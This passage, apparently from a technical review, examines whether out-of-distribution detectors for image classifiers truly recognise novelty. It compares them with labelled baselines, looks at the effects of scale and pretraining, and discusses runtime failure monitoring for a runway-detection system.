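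| ID data and outliers | With outlier labels | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, house numbers | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Film reviews, newsgroup posts | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| Scanned documents, résumés | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| Newsgroup posts, posts about Mac hardware | 88.2% | 59.5% |

Balachandran concludes that no unsupervised detector matches the labelled classifier, but the detailed results include an exception. When random noise replaced the switched-off attention, a plain Mahalanobis detector on the ordinary features scored 94.0% on news articles, compared with 91.8% for the labelled classifier. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the standard far-OOD test, the labelled classifier had almost no advantage.

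Other far outliers can still produce a large gap. Balachandran fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. A linear classifier trained with labels on the ordinary features scored 100.0%, while the better of Mahalanobis and kNN reached only 75.3%. In the idealised calculation, a shift of about 6 would produce this pattern. A ResNet-50 scored 98.3% on the same pair, and the same transformer architecture scored 99.8% when CIFAR-10 was the ID set. The failure is therefore specific to this combination of network and task.

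The labelled classifier can set the standard too low or too high. It is linear and uses only the last features, so a detector that also used earlier layers might beat it, and the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may be reducible. The classifier can also succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from. Balachandran's classifier separated STL-10 from CIFAR-10 perfectly, despite their shared classes. A detector that matched this result would reject images of airplanes and dogs, even though those classes are not new to the model.

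### Larger models and more pretraining

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion about scale. They tested 12 models, up to ViT-G/14, the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set, the labelled classifier had an error of more than 5% even with that model's features, and the best detector did worse.

The table gives the share of outliers missed by confidence scores at a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet-1k images.

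| Network | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 57.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 54.4% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | 48.0% | 34.4% | 56.2% | 44.8% |

Scale clearly helps, and some of the remaining misses on Textures are due to wrong labels. Wrong labels also weaken one of Li and colleagues' main examples, the "striped" category, because a confident answer is correct when the stripes belong to a zebra. Confidence scores did no better than chance on this category.

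The argument also applies less directly to pretrained models. It assumes a classifier trained only on ID classes, which wouldn't need to represent fur if those classes were vehicles. Pretraining a transformer on millions of varied photographs encourages it to learn such features. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, but deny that it changes what the scores measure.

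### Is a useful warning enough?

Someone who runs a classifier may not care whether a detector recognises novelty, as long as it warns them when the classifier is about to be wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging detectors by whether they give this warning. Far outliers are a favourable case by this standard. They belong to none of the classifier's classes, so any label it gives them is wrong and a warning is always justified.

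In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They class Mahalanobis, kNN and MSP as monitors of model failure, because a score computed inside the network can't show whether the input was unusual or the network misread it. They judge a monitor by the dangerous images it filters out, the dangerous images it lets through and the safe images it rejects.

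On this reply, the scores are still useful in practice, but outlier detection is a smaller part of safety. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 18 tests with new classes. In most of them, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on in-distribution images.

ID images would account for a much larger share of errors where outliers are rare. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ID images and one image in a thousand is an outlier. Among a million images, it makes 99,900 errors on ID images and 1,000 on outliers, so a perfect OOD detector catches about 1% of its errors. The detector may still be useful if outliers cause the worst accidents, but its usefulness in one setting is no evidence that it would recognise different outliers in another.

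### What the three explanations predict

For the high far-OOD scores, "real ability" should mean that a detector responds to unfamiliar content, including content that nobody chose in advance and that pretraining didn't cover. It may do so by noticing missing features. The rival explanations are that pretraining covered the test outliers and that the benchmarks can be passed by easier means, such as recognising the dataset. A near-perfect score on house numbers fits all three, but they differ on other tests:

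| Test | Real ability | Pretraining overlap | Easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use far outliers that pretraining didn't cover | Score stays high | Score falls | Score stays high if the source still differs |
| Remove the outlier classes from pretraining but keep its size and variety | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| Take ID images and far outliers from the same source | Score stays high | Score stays high if pretraining covered the outliers | Score falls |
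| Show known classes from a new source | Detector accepts most of them | No clear prediction | Detector rejects many of them |
| Use a simple pixel measure or a network without pretraining | Much lower score | Much lower score | Nearly the same score |

The explanations can also be true together, or each for a different pair of datasets.

Dietterich and Guyer ran an experiment close to the second test. They trained one network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same classes plus 80 more, and used the remaining 10 as outliers. The extra classes raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although neither network had trained on the outlier classes. Broader training can therefore help without class overlap, as we would expect if high scores reflect a real ability to detect novelty. However, the Mahalanobis score reached only 58.8% with the broader training. All the images also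 came from one dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about far outliers.

Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored much higher on ImageNet-OOD than others with nearly the same ImageNet-1k accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, and they attribute the higher scores to this overlap. However, models pretrained on ImageNet-21k also learn about thousands of other categories, and the comparison can't separate that benefit from the benefit of having seen the outliers.
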